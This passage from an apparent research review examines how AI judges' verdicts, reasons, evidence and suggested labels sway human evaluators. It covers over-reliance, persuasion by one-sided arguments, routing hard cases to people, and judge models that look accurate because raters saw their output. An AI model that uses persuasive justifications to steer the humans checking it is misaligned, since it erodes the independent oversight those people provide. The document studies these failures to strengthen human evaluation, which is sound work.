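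However, AI judges are an unreliable guide to how people will respond. When Carro and colleagues gave the debates to models without first instilling a belief in them, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that fall could be chance. Google DeepMind tested whether human raters need the opposing arguments or would do as well with the evidence alone by comparing different displays, one of which was a debate.

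## Should people see the model's verdict, its reasons or only its evidence?

Evaluators usually see a justification together with a verdict, and often with quotations or sources too. If they judge better or worse after seeing all of it, it's hard to tell which part was responsible. Researchers can find out by showing different groups different parts of the same output.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, separated the effect of explanations from that of recommendations. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test, with help from an AI model about as accurate as they were. Some groups saw the model's recommendation and confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

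On the beer reviews, people who saw only the recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for people alone. Adding an explanation of the recommended answer barely changed people's average accuracy, which was 88%. But on both the beer reviews and the logic questions, the explanation made people more accurate when the recommendation was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews did not show this pattern, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes there.

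Better-written arguments didn't solve the problem. One of the researchers wrote the arguments for the logic questions, using a test-preparation book for the right answers and matching its style for the wrong ones. People therefore read a competent case for whichever answer the AI recommended. Evaluators who use a generative reward model are in a similar position, because it can argue for either verdict, as Con-J did when researchers gave it hints.

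Explanations can still reduce over-reliance if they make the answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, explanations did not change how often people accepted a wrong answer. In hard mazes, where working alone took much more effort, people with explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's prediction. Over-reliance also fell when the explanation was easier to follow or when a correct answer paid more.

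The researchers conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. If checking an explanation takes as long as doing the task, many people will do neither and accept the AI's answer. A justification that points to a subtraction mistake is quick to check, but one that calls a response "more comprehensive" may require the evaluator to read both responses again in full.

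People and AI working together often do worse than the better of the two would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of over 100 experiments and found that, on average, the pair performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better partner. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents keep up to date, puts the shortfall at 0.35, but the margins of error overlap, so the difference isn't good evidence that the problem has grown. In the 2024 analysis, working together improved results where people were better than the AI and worsened them where the AI was better. This suggests giving people AI help mainly on cases where they outperform the AI.

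### Nine displays of the same fact-check

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with their AI rater, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to check facts. The model splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web and picks out quotations as evidence. It then writes an explanation of whether each claim is accurate, rates each claim, and finally rates the whole sentence.

The researchers ran the model 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs, which left about 33 on average. They took the majority verdict as the model's judgement and the share of outputs with that verdict as its confidence. If 20 of 33 outputs had the verdict "accurate", the confidence would be 0.61. A reward model trained on raters' preferences then selected which of the outputs with the majority verdict people would see.

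Individual people were right on 75.1% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI. But the main comparison of displays covers only the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people did better. One group worked without the AI's help but could search the web, and nine other groups each saw a different display of the AI's output. Every display came with a warning that the information could be misleading.

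An example in the paper shows why the choice of display might matter. The model judged a sentence describing strawberries as a good source of vitamin C to be accurate. Its reasons were that adults need 40 mg a day and that 100 g of strawberries contains 58.8 mg. But one of the quotations it collected gives a range of 5 to 50 mg per 100 g for fresh strawberries generally. At the bottom of that range, 100 g would supply only an eighth of the daily amount. The sentence may still be fair, but someone who read only the reasons wouldn't know about the range.

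The table shows how often individual people were right with five of the ten set-ups.

| What people saw | All 280 sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasons and judgements | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
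| Debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

(One caption in the paper gives the accuracy without help as 69.3%, but the statistical results give 67.3%, and the two figures for when the AI was right and wrong combine to almost the same number. The paper doesn't state the 45%, which follows from the other figures in its row.)

Evidence was the only display that significantly improved accuracy overall. It helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasons and judgements helped people most when the AI was right but also harmed them most when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

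The evidence may help even when the model's judgement is wrong, because the model can find the right web page but misread it. Jain and colleagues point out that their definition of over-reliance misses this, because they count the AI as wrong whenever it misjudges the sentence, even if every quotation is sound.

### More agreement or better judgement?

The signal detection measures used for critiques can also show whether a display helped people tell the AI's right judgements from its wrong ones. Here a hit means giving the same answer as the AI when it is right, and a false alarm means giving the same answer when it is wrong. The researchers reduced every answer to "accurate" or "inaccurate", so anyone who was wrong on the same sentence as the AI had, in effect, agreed with it. (They counted "can't confidently assess" as wrong too, which makes the calculation approximate.)

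Without help, people's answers matched 71.3% of the AI's right judgements and 38.5% of its wrong ones, a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.9. Showing people the evidence raised d′ to 1.2, so it mainly made them better at telling the AI's right judgements from its wrong ones. When the display also included the AI's reasons and judgements, d′ was only 1.0, but the threshold for agreeing (c) fell to −0.6, from −0.1 without help. The fuller display therefore mainly made people more willing to agree with the AI.

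The statistical support for evidence is weaker than this contrast suggests. If evidence made no difference, a gap this large between evidence and no help would occur by chance about 2% of the time. That would be fairly convincing in a single comparison, but the researchers compared nine displays with the same baseline, which made it more likely that at least one would show such a gap by chance. Evidence also did significantly better than a display of the judgement and confidence alone, but its lead over the display with reasons and judgements, 73.3% to 69.8%, could be due to chance.

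It's also unclear whether hiding the verdict makes the reasons safe to show. People were significantly less accurate on cases the AI got wrong when they saw its judgement together with either its confidence or its reasons. The harm wasn't significant when they saw the judgement alone, or the reasons without a judgement. But the estimated effect was −0.356 for the judgement with confidence, which was significant, and nearly the same, −0.343, for one of the displays where it wasn't. Reasons also tend to reveal the verdict. For example, a reader told that "multiple sources confirm" a claim can infer that the AI judged it accurate.

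### Two arguments at once

The debate display showed people two full outputs side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. Their accuracy was 64.9%, the lowest of any display, although the difference from working without help could be chance. Seeing both arguments seemed to prevent over-reliance, but it didn't help people on the sentences where the AI was right. They may have ignored the display.

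This was a weak form of debate. The model had no training in arguing for both sides, neither side could answer the other, and people had to read twice as much text as in the next longest display. In the experiments where debate helped people, the debaters usually had several rounds or access to a text that the judge couldn't see, whereas here people could search the web themselves. The result is evidence against showing raters two long justifications at once, but weaker evidence about debate between models trained for it.

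The debate display included the same evidence that had helped people when they saw it alone. The opposing arguments must therefore have cancelled the benefit, perhaps by making the quotations harder to notice or by making each side look equally well supported.

### When does help pay?

A simple rule shows when a display improves accuracy overall. Let a be the AI's accuracy on the cases people see. On those cases, a display raises people's accuracy by some gain when the AI is right and lowers it by some loss when the AI is wrong. The overall change is:

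change in accuracy = a × gain − (1 − a) × loss

The display therefore helps overall if a × gain is greater than (1 − a) × loss. Equivalently, the loss must be less than a / (1 − a) times the gain, where a / (1 − a) is the odds that the AI is right.

On the 280 sentences, a was 0.605, so the odds were about 1.5 to 1. The reasons and judgements raised accuracy from 71.3% to 86% when the AI was right, a gain of 14.7 points. The display would break even at a loss of:

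0.605 × 14.7 / 0.395 = 22.5 points

The actual loss was about 16.5 points, from 61.5% to 45%. The rule therefore gives a net benefit of about 2.4 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance in this experiment. Copying the AI every time would clearly have failed the test, with a gain of 28.7 points and a loss of 61.5, for a net fall of about 7 points to the AI's own 60.5%.

The evidence display produced a smaller gain in accuracy when the AI was right, 8 points, but people were also 2.5 points more accurate when the AI was wrong, though that second gain could be chance. The overall gain was nearly 6 points.

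Based on the same figures, the fuller display would probably do better than evidence alone once the AI was right on more than about 74% of the cases shown, assuming the display's gain and loss stayed the same. That threshold is only a rough guide, because the gain and loss would change with the cases. But Jain and colleagues also found that some of the fuller displays did better than evidence alone on sentences where the AI was more confident, which fits the direction of the estimate.

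An evaluator's own skill also matters. Someone who is already right on 95% of the cases where the AI is right can gain at most 5 percentage points on those cases, but their accuracy could fall a lot on the cases where the AI is wrong. The rule also treats all mistakes alike. A medical editor who worries more about approving a false sentence than about rejecting a true one would have to count the two kinds of mistake separately.

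### Sending only the hard cases to people

Jain and colleagues' routing rule sends the 280 low-confidence sentences to people and leaves the rest to the AI. The overall accuracy follows from:

overall accuracy = AI accuracy + share sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI accuracy on those cases)

The share is 280 / 1,918, or 0.146. In the first round of the study, several people rated each sentence without help, and their majority vote was right on 71.3% of the 280. (The same number in the table is a coincidence.) This gives:

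87.7 + 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 89.3%

The researchers later collected more ratings from people who saw the evidence, and the majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences:

87.7 + 0.146 × (84.5 − 60.5) = 91.2%

The paper reports 91.3%, and the difference is due to rounding. Errors fell from 12.3% of sentences with the AI alone to 8.7%, a reduction of more than a quarter.

But this rise can't all be due to the evidence. To get enough ratings for a majority vote, the researchers opened the experiment to everyone who had taken part before, so many of the raters had practice. In another round, experienced raters had no help and routing still reached 90.3% accuracy, which implies that their majority vote was right on about 78% of the 280 sentences. The clearest measure of the evidence's effect is the original comparison between individuals, where evidence raised accuracy by 6 points. Because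 only 14.6% of sentences go to people, that gain would raise overall accuracy by about 0.9 points.

Routing affects which display is best because it leaves people with the cases where the AI's conclusions are least trustworthy. The AI was right about 92% of the time on the sentences it kept. Showing people its reasons and judgements on those sentences would do little harm, since there would be few mistakes to copy, but people would also add little. A developer who tested displays on all 1,918 sentences might therefore choose one that works badly on the 280 that reach people.

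Routing works only if the AI's confidence tracks its accuracy. It did fairly well in this study, but many models are confident when they are wrong. Jain and colleagues also chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences they reported results on, which probably makes the gain look slightly larger than it would be on new sentences. The exact value doesn't seem critical, since a range of thresholds below 0.74 beat the AI alone.

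### When people get better at the task

In their last round of experiments, Jain and colleagues again let anyone in the pool take part, including people who had done the task before or worked on other teams' fact-checking. Without help, individuals averaged 82.7% accuracy on all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round, and 74.1% on the 280 hard ones, up from 67.3%. They did slightly better without help than the earlier group had done with the evidence.

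The evidence no longer made a significant difference. Under routing and majority votes, overall accuracy was 90.5% with it and 90.3% without it. The fullest display, which contained the search results, evidence, reasons, judgements and confidence, now made people less accurate. Those who saw it were right on 70.0% of the hard sentences, 4.1 points lower than people without help. If this display did not lower accuracy when the AI was right, the break-even rule implies that it lowered accuracy by at least about 10 points when the AI was wrong.

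Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice, but some of it could come from selection if people who were good at the task were more likely to return. In either case, a display that helps beginners may not help experienced evaluators, who may already know how to find the same web pages. If a company tests an assistant once and keeps it for a year, its best raters could perform worse with it.

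In a separate test, the researchers doubled the hourly pay of anyone who completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% of them right. People without help became more accurate on the sentences that the AI got wrong, from 61.4% to 67.1%. But among those who saw the AI's reasons and judgements, the bonus didn't reduce over-reliance, in contrast to the maze studies. Checking the reasons may have taken too much effort even at the higher rate, or people who want to be right may copy an assistant that they believe is better than they are.

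Evidence did not significantly improve accuracy in this test either. People with the bonus were right 72.4% of the time with the evidence and 68.9% without it. The difference is in the same direction as the original result but about half as large.

All the displays slowed people down. Search results alone took the longest, probably because there was so much to read, but barely improved accuracy, so the benefit of the selected quotations can't come only from people spending longer on each sentence. The AI had saved people the work of finding the relevant passages in pages of results, which Vasconcelos and colleagues would expect to help.

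### Do reasons do harm if the evidence is at hand?

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) found less harm from reasons. In the experiment, 208 people judged a fact-checking model's verdicts on eight claims, half of which the model got wrong. Everyone saw the verdict and a confidence score, and could open two source documents in the same window. One group also read reasons for the verdict, another read an explanation of why the model was or wasn't certain, and a third got no explanation.

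People could use the model's verdict or do more research. They used wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time when they saw the model's reasons, 32.1% when they saw the explanation of uncertainty and 35.5% when they saw neither. These differences could be due to chance. All three groups used right verdicts much more often, 73.4% of the time on average.

Reasons did change how people used the evidence. Among participants given no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 57% of those who read reasons and 55% of those who read about the model's uncertainty. Some used the explanations as summaries, while others compared them with the documents and found errors in the model's logic. People who trusted the model more relied more on its explanations and less on the evidence, although these links were weak.

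This experiment doesn't contradict the Google DeepMind results, because Warren and colleagues tested only the effect of adding reasons to a verdict and evidence. Everyone saw the verdict, so any harm it did would affect all three groups equally. No group worked without the AI, so the experiment can't show whether people would have judged the claims better alone. Participants could also ask for more research instead of choosing "true" or "false", so those who were unsure could easily avoid a wrong verdict.

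The study suggests that layout affects whether people look at the evidence. Warren and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which only 10–28% of people followed links to outside sources. In their own experiment, where the documents were a click away on the same screen, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim.

Quotations can mislead people too. The researchers removed the sources' names to avoid bias, and some participants instead judged a passage's reliability by whether it contained statistics. People who do this could trust a false claim because it includes a precise percentage. The Google DeepMind display included each quotation's web address, so people could at least see who had published it.

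### How long should an explanation be?

A reader is unlikely to check reasons that are too long to read, but very short ones may leave out the step that went wrong. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 24 professionals and 15 questions from a test of critical thinking. For each question, participants read an analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion from GPT-5 and decided whether the output was correct. In seven of the outputs, the researchers had changed the conclusion to a wrong one but left the analysis unchanged.

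The researchers divided the outputs, which ranged from 42 to 150 words, into three groups by length. The table shows the estimated chance that a participant judged an output correctly, with the 95% confidence interval in brackets.

| Length | Correct output | Wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 72% (53–85%) | 25% (13–42%) |
| Medium | 81% (72–88%) | 54% (36–71%) |
| Long | 80% (54–93%) | 31% (17–49%) |

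People caught the most errors in medium-length outputs, but the intervals are wide and overlap. There were only seven wrong outputs across the three groups, so one easy question could produce much of the difference. The researchers also didn't test the same explanation at different lengths, so the longer outputs may have belonged to different kinds of question. The result justifies testing different lengths, but not choosing a particular word count.

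In each wrong output, the analysis supported one answer and the conclusion gave the other, so a reader could find the planted error without knowing anything about the subject. Some participants did, including one who wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". But people accepted the wrong conclusion more than two-thirds of the time, whether the output was short or long. They tended to defer to the conclusion instead of checking whether it followed from the analysis.

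Con-J sometimes produced this kind of contradiction between justification and verdict without anyone planting it, and its verdict was then more likely to be wrong. Evaluators can notice the conflict only if they see both, and the experiment suggests that many won't notice unless the display draws attention to it. Friedman and colleagues propose separating the steps of the reasoning from the conclusion, though they didn't test this. More often, a model's reasons support its wrong verdict, so checking for consistency won't catch the error.

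### What counts as evidence for a preference?

The Google DeepMind assistant checked facts rather than predicting preferences as a reward model does. It judged single sentences that were either accurate or inaccurate, each with a label from three trained raters. The sentences came from a chatbot of late 2023 and early 2024. The researchers had screened the crowd workers in the experiments for general competence but not for fact-checking skill. Subject experts might gain less from the evidence, and people might outperform a stronger AI on fewer sentences.

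Some preference judgements have parts that people could check in the same way. For the question about two ocean species, a display could list the animals that each response names and leave the evaluator to count them. For code, it could show which tests each version passes. For the advertisements with a limit of 100, it could give the character and word counts. In each case, the model would do the searching or counting and the person would draw the conclusion. None of these studies tested such a display with preference judgements.

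It is harder to find separate evidence that one poem is more moving than another, or that one reply is kinder. A model can quote relevant lines, but the evaluator already has both texts, and choosing which lines to quote is a way of arguing for a verdict.

Routing cases to people has a similar problem. A developer could treat a scalar reward model's predicted probability as its confidence and send people the cases near 50%. Low confidence on a factual question may mean that the model couldn't find the answer but a person might. On a question of taste, it may mean that labellers are split about evenly between the two responses. Another person's choice would then add one more opinion, and without a correct answer the developer couldn't count how often routing helped or hurt.

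## What do explanations do to judgements that have no correct answer?

Suppose a user asks for a message to a friend whose dog has died, and a chatbot writes, "Fourteen years is a long walk. I'm sorry it's over." An evaluator gives it 4 out of 5 for warmth. She then reads a judge model's justification, which calls the line about the walk flippant, and lowers her rating to 2. (The example is invented.)

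She may have skimmed past the line and now agree that it could hurt someone who is grieving, in which case the justification corrected her. Or she may still find the line touching but doubt herself because the model sounds so sure, in which case it only persuaded her. Her rating is the same either way. If some readers like the line and others don't, and all of them read the same justification, their ratings may also converge on 2 and hide their disagreement, which can't be seen from her rating alone.

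### When is a changed mind a mistake?

Researchers can count over-reliance on factual questions because they know when the model is wrong, but on subjective questions they often have no right answer to check against. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments, points out that AI can still help with subjective decisions, though people's performance may be a poor measure of how much it helps. Most of the experiments it covers used tasks with right answers.

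If researchers treated the majority opinion as the right answer, they would count an evaluator with a minority taste as wrong and a model that talked her out of it as helpful. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It compares models' labels with people's in 14 studies and finds that they disagree mostly on texts that also divide people, which suggests that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity rather than model error. It's therefore unclear whether an evaluator who rejects the model's label on such a text is under-relying on the model, or whether one who accepts it is over-relying.

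Another standard is the evaluator's own values, but a model's reasons may match those values even when its verdict does not. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan et al., 2026) measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation. Three chatbots gave advice. The first recommended the option that fit the person's values, for reasons that matched those values. The second recommended the same option for other reasons, and the third recommended the opposite option for reasons that matched the person's values.

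When people chose which chatbot they would ask for advice, they picked the third 40% of the time, about 10 percentage points more than the one that matched only the decision and 8 more than the one that matched both. The researchers inferred the favoured option from the questionnaire, so some people may have preferred the "opposite" one. Still, the result suggests that an evaluator may welcome reasons that lead away from the verdict one would expect from her values. Counting how often she adopts the model's verdict wouldn't show whether she also accepted its reasons.

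### Arguing for and against the same answer

*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) tested how far written reasons can move a judgement by having a model argue both sides. The study took 100 questions from two tests of common sense, one about social situations and one about general knowledge, and for each question used the expected answer and another picked at random. For each answer, GPT-4o wrote one argument that the answer was plausible and another that it was implausible, each at most two sentences long. GPT-4o was told to defend each side "no matter what".

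One question is where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the expected answer is "bedroom". The argument for this answer is that bedrooms are private and quiet, and the argument against it is that people in many households share them.

People rated each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Five people rated each answer with the argument for it, five with the argument against it, and five with both, for 3,000 ratings in all. The ratings without an argument came from the group's earlier study. The table shows the averages.

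| Answer | No argument | For | Against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social, expected | 4.11 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| Social, other | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| General, expected | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| General, other | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

Arguments against an answer lowered its rating in every row, and lowered it most for the expected answers, which had started highest. Arguments in favour raised the ratings of the other answers by nearly half a point but lowered those of the expected ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that defending something obvious can undersell it. For example, the rating for "music room" as the place where a teacher plays the piano to students fell by a point after GPT-4o explained that this was "plausible".

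The separate baseline allows another explanation. If the new raters avoided the ends of the scale, ratings for the expected answers would fall and ratings for the others would rise, even if the supporting arguments had no effect. Comparing "for" with "against" avoids this problem because both sets of ratings come from the new raters. The same kind of answer scored between 0.6 and 1.1 points higher when GPT-4o had argued for it than when it had argued against it. One point is the difference between "plausible" and "likely", and that difference depended largely on which side the researchers had told the model to take.

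But an argument written on request can still contain a good point. In another question, Riley wraps a blanket around their arms to keep warm, and the expected answer to what Riley needs to do first is "get a blanket from the closet". GPT-4o objected that the blanket might already be at hand, which is fair, since the story never mentions a closet. The average rating then fell by 3.2 points on a five-point scale, so it ended at 1.8 or lower, below "technically possible", even though fetching a blanket from a closet is clearly possible. The raters seem to have learned something from the objection but given it far too much weight, although a single case with only five ratings per condition proves little.

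### Do the reasons matter, or only the verdict?

Each of GPT-4o's arguments also showed whether it was for or against the answer, so the ratings might have changed as much if people had read only a verdict such as "this answer is implausible". The experiment had no group that read only a verdict.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) made that comparison for a moral question in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*. They asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Everyone first read advice written by ChatGPT, either for or against sacrificing one person to save five. Half the versions included its argument, and half gave only the recommendation. The researchers told some people that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral advisor. The table shows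 how many people thought it right to push the stranger.

| Supposed source | Argument included? | Advice in favour | Advice against |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |

The advice made a very large difference, but including an argument did not increase it. If anything, the gap between the two kinds of advice was slightly wider without an argument. Yet people rated ChatGPT's advice as more plausible with an argument (3.95 on a scale from 0 to 6) than without one (3.29). Krügel and colleagues think people followed the advice to escape a painful choice and then found reasons for having followed it. If so, an evaluator could sincerely report that a justification had convinced her when the verdict alone would have had the same effect.

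The experiment covers one dilemma, which the researchers chose because advice had strongly swayed people on it before. They excluded anyone who couldn't recall the advice or its source, and they had no control group without advice. Reasons may matter more when people rate the warmth of a message, because the task is less distressing than deciding whether to kill someone and an argument can point to particular words in the message. Finding out would require running the same comparison on warmth ratings.

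### Suggested labels without reasons

In two other experiments, people saw a model's labels without any reasons. These experiments measure how much a suggested label influences people's judgements, so they can't show whether an explanation would strengthen or weaken that influence.

In the earlier study, *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts assigned topics to each paragraph of long interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert worked on one interview with GPT-4's suggestions and another without them. The experts' agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 71.5% with suggestions and 43.9% without. On this measure, 0 is chance and 100% is perfect agreement, so the figures aren't the share of labels that matched.

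All four experts agreed with the model more when they saw its suggestions, but the increase ranged from 3 points to 55. Each expert's two interviews were different, and with so few people the averages are only a rough guide. Excluding one expert whom interruptions had delayed, the experts also worked faster with the suggestions, at 225 words a minute instead of 96. The faster speed is close to an ordinary reading speed and leaves little time to consider other topics.

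*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a much larger test with 410 crowd workers. Most of them labelled 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines, using a list of 20 themes such as "Family & Friends" and "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt. Some worked without suggestions, some saw a line of suggested labels, with or without a note that the labels came from AI, and some saw the suggested labels already highlighted on the form.

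The suggestions didn't make these workers faster. They took 54 seconds per excerpt without help and between 66 and 91 with it, though those with help also had to rate the suggestions. The workers with help felt they understood the task better and were more confident in their answers, but they did no better on questions that checked their understanding.

GPT-4's suggestions greatly changed the labels that the five people chose. A majority chose only 40% of GPT-4's labels without help, but 81–87% when they saw its suggestions, depending on the display. The number of excerpts labelled as showing that people had based their vaccine decisions on data rose from 4 to 19. Someone using the labels to plan a health campaign would have seen this theme go from the rarest personal motive to the joint second most common.

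Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against the majority labels, as a developer might to check a model's accuracy. Its average F1 was 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions, though GPT-4's own labels were the same both times. This increase matters for anyone who uses human labels to validate a judge model.

The workers may have been right to accept many of the suggestions. It is easy to overlook a theme in a list of 20, and the suggestions could have reminded people of themes that the excerpts did contain. Perhaps 15 more speakers did talk about data. The change in the totals can't show whether the added labels were correct, but new readers could check by reading those excerpts without knowing which labels the model had suggested.

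### When everyone reads the same suggestion

Even if each evaluator has good reason to accept a suggestion, the group can lose information. Suppose 30% of readers find the line about the long walk flippant. If five evaluators judge it independently, the chance that none of them objects is 0.7⁵, or 17%, so the developer will usually hear at least one objection. Suppose instead that all five first read a justification that praises the line, and it persuades half of those who would have objected. The chance that nobody objects rises to 0.85⁵, or 44%.

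A reward model trained on such choices would also learn the wrong strength of preference. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 70:30 split between two responses corresponds to a score difference of 0.85, and an 85:15 split to a difference of 1.73. The model would therefore learn a gap about twice as large as readers' own tastes support. If it then wrote justifications for other evaluators, those would express an exaggerated preference that an earlier justification had helped to create.

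The crowd workers' labels show this kind of convergence. The rate at which all five people chose a label that GPT-4 had picked rose from 8% without help to between 28% and 38% with suggestions. It was highest when the form already had the labels highlighted. Schroeder and colleagues point out that researchers often take agreement between labellers as a sign that the labels are reliable. But labellers who have all seen the same suggestions may agree with one another only because each of them agrees with the model.

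Suggestions can also narrow what people look for. In Choi and colleagues' study, four experts drew up a list of topics before assigning any. The two who worked without the model agreed on 27 topics, while the two who started from the model's list ended up with 12, most of which the model had suggested. The four then combined their lists into a final list of 20. Five of those 20 topics were missing from the model's list, including policing and surveillance, which took up little of the interviews but which the experts insisted on keeping. If all four had started from the model's list, they might never have raised that topic.

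Some disagreement is noise from people who misread the text or clicked the wrong box, and losing it does no harm. But *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* cites research showing that disagreement can be informative on subjective tasks such as recognising hate speech. It warns that model judges may hide this disagreement because they tend to agree with one another more than people do. One way to tell the two kinds apart is to ask the same people again without help. Those who misread the text will probably change their answers, while those who disliked a joke will probably dislike it again.

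### Separating correction from persuasion

Repeating the question also helps show why an evaluator changed her mind, if researchers also control what she reads. They could randomly assign evaluators of the condolence message to see no advice, only a rating of 2, an argument against the message, an argument for it, or both arguments. A week later, the group that read only the argument against the message would rate it again without seeing the argument. The table gives invented average ratings for two extreme outcomes.

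| What evaluators see | The criticism reveals a real fault | The criticism only sways them |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| A bare rating of 2 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Argument against | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Argument for | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Both arguments | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Argument against, a week later | 2.7 | 3.6 |

With only the "no advice" and "argument against" groups, the two columns would look the same, because ratings drop from 3.8 to 2.6 in both. The columns differ only in the other groups. If evaluators have noticed a real fault, a bare rating should influence them much less than the argument does, and praise from the other side shouldn't make the fault disappear. In the right-hand column, evaluators' ratings follow whichever side the researchers assigned, so the advice is affecting those ratings more than the message is.

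Palta and colleagues' results fall between these extremes. For the expected answers to the social questions, the average rating was 2.72 with the argument against and 3.36 with both arguments. Part of the drop with the argument against therefore came from hearing only one side. However, hearing both sides doesn't necessarily improve people's judgement. It can push them towards the middle of the scale, which would explain why the ratings of expected and unexpected answers were closer together with both arguments than with none.

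A rating a week later is also hard to interpret. If the drop has vanished, the evaluator may have been swayed only briefly, or she may have forgotten a fault she did see. If it has lasted, she may have learned something, she may remember her previous answer, or she may still be persuaded by a mistaken explanation. The group that saw no advice should also rate the message again, to show how much ratings change on their own.

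A better test would also attach the same criticism to a message that doesn't deserve it. Some evaluators could see the criticism that the tone is flippant alongside the original message, and others could see it alongside a plain version, "I'm so sorry about your dog. Fourteen years is a long time to love someone." If the rating falls only for the original, evaluators are checking the criticism against the message, but if it falls equally for both, they are accepting the criticism without checking it.

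Researchers would need to repeat such tests as models improve, because *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI changed people's political opinions more than elite competitive debaters did. Some evaluators in the same group may have seen a real fault while others gave in, and the group's average of 2.6 doesn't show which did which.

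## How can the human remain an independent check?

Developers usually test a judge model by comparing its verdicts with people's. The comparison is circular if those people have already read the judge's verdict and reasons, because the judge may have caused some of the agreement. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, GPT-4 looked far more accurate when the people labeling the data had seen its suggestions.

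The same problem arises when a judge grades work that it helped to produce. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz et al., 2025) demonstrates this with 60 search systems and an automatic grader called UMBRELA. At first, UMBRELA and human assessors disagreed about which system was better in about 8% of pairs. The researchers then used UMBRELA to reorder each system's results, which improved them by human standards but raised the disagreement to 18% of pairs. Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 out of 1 from UMBRELA but only 0.68 to 0.72 from people. A developer who trains a chatbot with a reward model and then grades it with the same model risks getting similarly inflated scores.

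### Should people correct the judge's scores?

In *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, Dietz argues that adding a person often doesn't solve the problem. In one common arrangement, the judge scores a response and a person changes the score if they disagree. The score anchors the person's judgment, and a tired or hurried reviewer may approve nearly everything. Developers often give the corrections back to the judge as examples, so it learns from labels it has already influenced.

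Dietz considers it safer for people to grade a set of examples before they see any scores, but this leaves them without help. They have to reduce a long response and a complex rubric to one number, and they may overlook something or interpret the rubric differently.

People miss things when they work alone. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) had trained assessors and GPT-4o decide whether a cited passage fully, partly or not at all supported a sentence. Their labels matched 56% of the time when the assessors worked alone and 72% when they could see GPT-4o's label. The rise looks partly like anchoring, but some of it may come from assessors correcting their own mistakes, and the two conditions also covered different topics. Another person judged a sample of the disagreements from scratch. Where the assessors had worked alone, this person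 agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31%. Some assessors had missed supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage.

Help from a model can also save money. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had professional translators mark errors in German translations, either from scratch or starting with errors that a GPT-4 system had already marked. With this help, the time per passage fell only from 58 seconds to 52. The time per marked error fell from 71 seconds to 31, mainly because the translators who had help ended up with over three times as many marked errors. The researchers estimate that skipping passages in which the system found no errors could save up to 24% of the budget and barely change the results.

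One argument for skipping passages that the AI left unmarked is partly circular. Translators rarely marked any errors in these passages, and Zouhar and colleagues infer from this that the AI missed few. But those translators had seen that the AI found nothing there.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

An evaluator can also commit to a verdict before seeing the model's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion immediately. Others either decided first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it.

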